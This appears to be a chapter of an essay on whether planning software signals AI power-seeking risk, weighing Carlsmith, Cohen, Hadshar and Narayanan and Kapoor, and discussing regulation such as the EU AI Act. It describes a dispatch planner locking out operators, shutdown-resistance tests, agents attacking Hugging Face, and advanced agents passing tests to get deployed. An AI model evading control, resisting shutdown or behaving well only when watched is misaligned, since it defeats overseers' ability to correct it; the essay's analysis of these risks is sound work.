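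Even if planning is necessary for power-seeking, it can be a poor warning sign. Suppose companies use 10,000 programs that plan, and 20 of them would seek power if they got the chance. An inspector who flags every planner catches all 20, but only 1 flag in 500 is right. If 100 of the planners, including those 20, also model the people who run them, an inspector who flags only these is right 1 time in 5. Under these assumptions, programs that don't plan are no cause for worry, but planning alone makes a program hardly more worrying than average.

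Carlsmith makes a narrower prediction, that systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness will tend to seek power if they also have faulty objectives. He calls this an empirical claim, but evidence against it would have to come from systems that meet his conditions. A dispatch program has no strategic awareness, and its owners are usually happy with its objective, so Carlsmith would also expect it to behave well. The simulated shop agents come closer to meeting his conditions because they plan and know what power is, but running a vending machine is not what he means by advanced capability.

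### Does strategic awareness do all the work?

If the older planners are harmless without strategic awareness, and trouble starts with systems that seem to have it, a sceptic could argue that planning may have nothing to do with the danger.

The reply is that knowledge is harmless until something uses it to choose actions. Nobody tries to contain an encyclopaedia that explains how coups succeed. Carlsmith counts a system as strategically aware only if it uses its broad model when it makes plans. The ten-hour dispatch planner locked the operators out because it had an equation linking the maintenance job to the console and searched for the cheapest schedule. A program that used the same equation only to predict the savings from a given schedule would not lock anyone out, unless a person kept asking it about schedules and picked the one with the highest predicted savings.

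Strategic awareness is a more useful warning sign than planning because it is much rarer in ordinary software. But awareness may be hard to keep out of a system. Carlsmith points out that training a system on large amounts of internet text is a bad way to limit what it understands about its situation, and that it might work out facts its designers never gave it.

Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed a design that restricts an agent's objective rather than its knowledge. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, he describes an agent that works with one person in a sealed room. When the person presses the button to leave, the agent's episode ends before the door opens, and the agent pursues reward only within that episode. It might be able to predict how its answers could change the outside world, but causing those changes would not increase its reward. Cohen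 admits that such an agent would be inconvenient for many businesses. The agent could also have an incentive to keep the person from leaving if a longer stay meant more reward.

### Who would have noticed?

The evidence that planners have a clean record comes from companies, regulators, a union group and reporters describing particular planners. None of their accounts includes a systematic search of incident databases and regulators' files for a planner that took resources or evaded control, which would be a stronger test.

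Such a search would have gaps too. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, note in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports. It therefore covers only incidents that journalists heard about and thought worth reporting. A delivery program that used some extra computer time would probably not make the news.

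The closest thing to a general survey is Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which covers published evidence on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals or seek power. She found many systems that exploited badly written objectives, but no public example of misaligned power-seeking. Her review came two years before Palisade Research's shutdown tests.

How much the absence of reports means depends on who was watching. A grid program's prices decide what generating companies earn, so an unexplained change costs somebody money, and an independent monitor studies the results. ORION's critics in the drivers' union had reason to publicise anything alarming, but they complained about one-way streets and pressure from managers. NASA's engineers checked the satellite software's memory use for faults. Almost everyone in a position to notice a problem with the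 cooling and stock programs worked for the companies involved.

An operator would notice at once if a planner ignored a command to stop, but small changes that help the planner keep its position would be harder to spot. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar contrast between transport, where it's fairly easy to trace harm to a faulty product, and social media, where researchers still argue about what the algorithms cause. A blackout is like a transport accident, while a ride-hailing dispatch system that gradually moved drivers to its own advantage would be more like a social media feed, with many small effects and no obvious source.

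### What 105,120 clean plans are worth

A grid program makes 105,120 plans a year. If each were an independent trial with a 1 in 35,000 chance of including an attempt to gain power, there would be three attempts a year on average, and the chance of a year without any would be about 5 per cent. A year without an attempt would then be good evidence that the true chance is lower than 1 in 35,000.

The plans are not independent, because the same program makes all of them. PJM's ramping error in October 2025 affected its choice of stations for three weeks because every run used the same wrong assumption. A fault that appears only when two particular lines fail during a heatwave might stay hidden for twenty years, however many plans the program makes.

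Counting designs is fairer. Seven kinds of older planner, from grid dispatch to ride-hailing, have no record of seeking power. But if 35 per cent of all planner designs sought power, seven designs picked at random would still have a 5 per cent chance of including none that did. So seven clean designs would be good evidence only against rates above about a third, even if they had been picked at random, which these were not.

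Even that gives the record too much weight, because these planners had little or no opportunity to seek power. Suppose an engineer considers two theories equally likely. Under the first, planners that can disable their own controls do so in 30 per cent of runs, and under the second they never do. A planner that can't disable its controls will have a clean record under both theories, so its record shouldn't change her view. But if a planner could disable its controls and didn't in twenty runs, the number in the proposed shop experiment, she should think the second theory more than 1,200 times as likely as the first.

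Hadshar writes that AI systems in 2023 may have lacked the general ability or the persistence in pursuing goals that power-seeking requires. Several of the six AI researchers she interviewed said that observed cases were only a small part of why they worried. None of the six was a sceptic, so their answers don't show what the field as a whole thinks.

The engineer's twenty runs would again lose their value if the planner could recognise a test. Cohen argues in the interview that a sufficiently advanced agent would realise it must pass to be deployed, and would behave well until then. Its record would be clean whether or not it was safe. These tests are therefore most informative for planners that can misbehave but cannot tell that they are being tested.

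### Bounded services and normal tools

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report that advanced AI could take the form of many services with bounded tasks instead of a single agent with open-ended goals. The older planners give his argument considerable support, because they run grids and restock shops without any general understanding of the world.

Carlsmith, who cites Drexler's report, describes how separate services could together plan to raise a company's earnings, though none of them is trying to do so. One predicts the company's long-term earnings under a given plan, and a second generates plans that the first predicts will do well. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks.

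ERCOT already links its commitment, network-checking, dispatch and frequency programs in this way to run a grid, but together they still model only power stations, lines and demand. Carlsmith's company would be different because predicting what judges think takes broad knowledge of people. Dividing a job into services gives less protection if one service models people that broadly and the others act on its predictions.

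Narayanan and Kapoor also favour narrow tools. They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and would rather limit the power AI systems get than rely on giving them the right goals. When part of a task is too fast for people, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate that part and people keep control of the whole. Texas's four-second frequency control works this way.

They consider human approval of every decision an extreme form of control that tends to become rubber-stamping. They prefer audits, monitoring, access limited to what the job needs, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. The cooling program in Luo and colleagues' trial had such a circuit breaker.

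Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the older planners well, but so does Carlsmith's, because he also expects narrow tools to be harmless. The two sides disagree about more capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a company would give a system important decisions only after it had proved reliable in less critical work. They say a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would soon be switched off and redesigned. That is roughly what happened to UPS's first routing program.

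The record is less reassuring for agents that can do damage during the trial period. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking part in a security test. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but see it as an engineering problem in which developers have an advantage because they can examine a system from the inside. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk could be zero and research could help settle whether it is.

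### A ban on some long-term planners

Narayanan and Kapoor say that reinforcement learning towards a single objective over a long horizon is notorious for going wrong. They mention a boat-racing program that kept circling to hit the same targets for points and never finished the race. They expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that the same design could be extremely dangerous once it plans far better than people. An advanced system built to maximise a reward that people can withhold has a strong incentive to remove those people from the process when it gets the chance. The paper extends this argument to all long-term planning agents. Because tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in sufficiently capable agents, it proposes that governments ban developers from building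 such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

In the interview, Cohen describes a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Amazon's stock program arguably fits, since its training favoured orders that raise profit with no end date. Cohen agrees that some systems within the definition would be harmless. The rule therefore depends mainly on the words "sufficiently capable" to separate a stock program from the systems that worry him, and he would have lawmakers write proxies for capability into it. He would relax the ban once researchers knew how to make such agents safe.

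None of the older planners is capable enough for the ban to cover, so they are not evidence against this proposal. Without the capability threshold, though, governments would be banning planners such as the software that restocks shops.

### The pull towards broader agents

If narrow planners do the job, companies may have little reason to build broader ones. Carlsmith lists the benefits of specialisation among the reasons an automated economy might not need strategically aware planners, and he warns that people have a poor record of guessing which human abilities a machine will need for a task. He would take substantial comfort if broad planners turned out not to be especially useful.

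He still expects developers to be drawn toward such systems, mainly because so many valuable tasks involve pursuing a goal in a complicated world full of other people. Broad systems may also be the cheapest to build. He compares this to a market where customers end up with flammable tables they don't want because the only affordable wood is flammable. Planning and awareness might even appear in systems whose developers wanted neither.

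The cases include examples of both tendencies. Amazon's narrow program buys stock well, but Andon Labs has still put a language model in charge of a real shop, where the job includes hiring and negotiating as well as ordering. Carlsmith expects this sort of work to attract broad planners. FM Logistic instead ran its warehouse on a narrow program that a language model had written.

### How the European Union sorts planners

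The European Union's AI Act applies to "AI systems", so it can cover only planners that meet its definition of that term. Under the Act, an AI system operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how to apply the definition.

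The Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up traditional methods, even if they use machine learning, because it considers that they don't go beyond "basic data processing". Many years of established use is one sign that a system belongs in this group. The Commission's example is a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate power and bandwidth. It also excludes classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead using a fixed scoring rule.

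By this reasoning, a grid operator's solver and ORION would probably fall outside the definition. But the Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, so a lawyer could argue that they fall within it. The Commission clearly treats reinforcement learning as an AI technique, so the definition would probably cover Alibaba's restocking program. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic regression, which the Commission mentions when discussing the exclusion, does fall within the Act's definition.

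The guidelines aren't binding, the EU's Court of Justice has the final say, and each system needs its own assessment. This uncertainty may matter little in practice. The Commission says the Act puts no requirements on the vast majority of AI systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that most high-risk industries already have strict rules that apply whether or not AI is used.

The exclusion still shows why it is risky to regulate planners by the method they use. The dispatch planner that locked out its operators could be an ordinary mixed-integer program, which might fall outside the European definition, while Alibaba's harmless restocking program falls inside it. A program's age is no better as a test, because an engineer can change a program that has run safely for decades by adding one equation.

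Other criteria are too broad. A rule that covered everything that plans would include thousands of scheduling programs. *Position* (2025), an academic paper, calls in its subtitle for rules based on "autonomous action sequences". If that meant how long a system acts without a person, the EO-1 satellite would be among the most heavily regulated planners in this history.

A more useful rule would have inspectors check whether anything the planner can do affects people's ability to stop or correct it, and whether its objective or training could reward that effect. They could check both for a dispatch program by reading its variables and equations. A language-model agent with an email account has no such list, so inspectors would have to look at which accounts, tools and money it can reach, and test it without knowing for certain whether it recognises the test.
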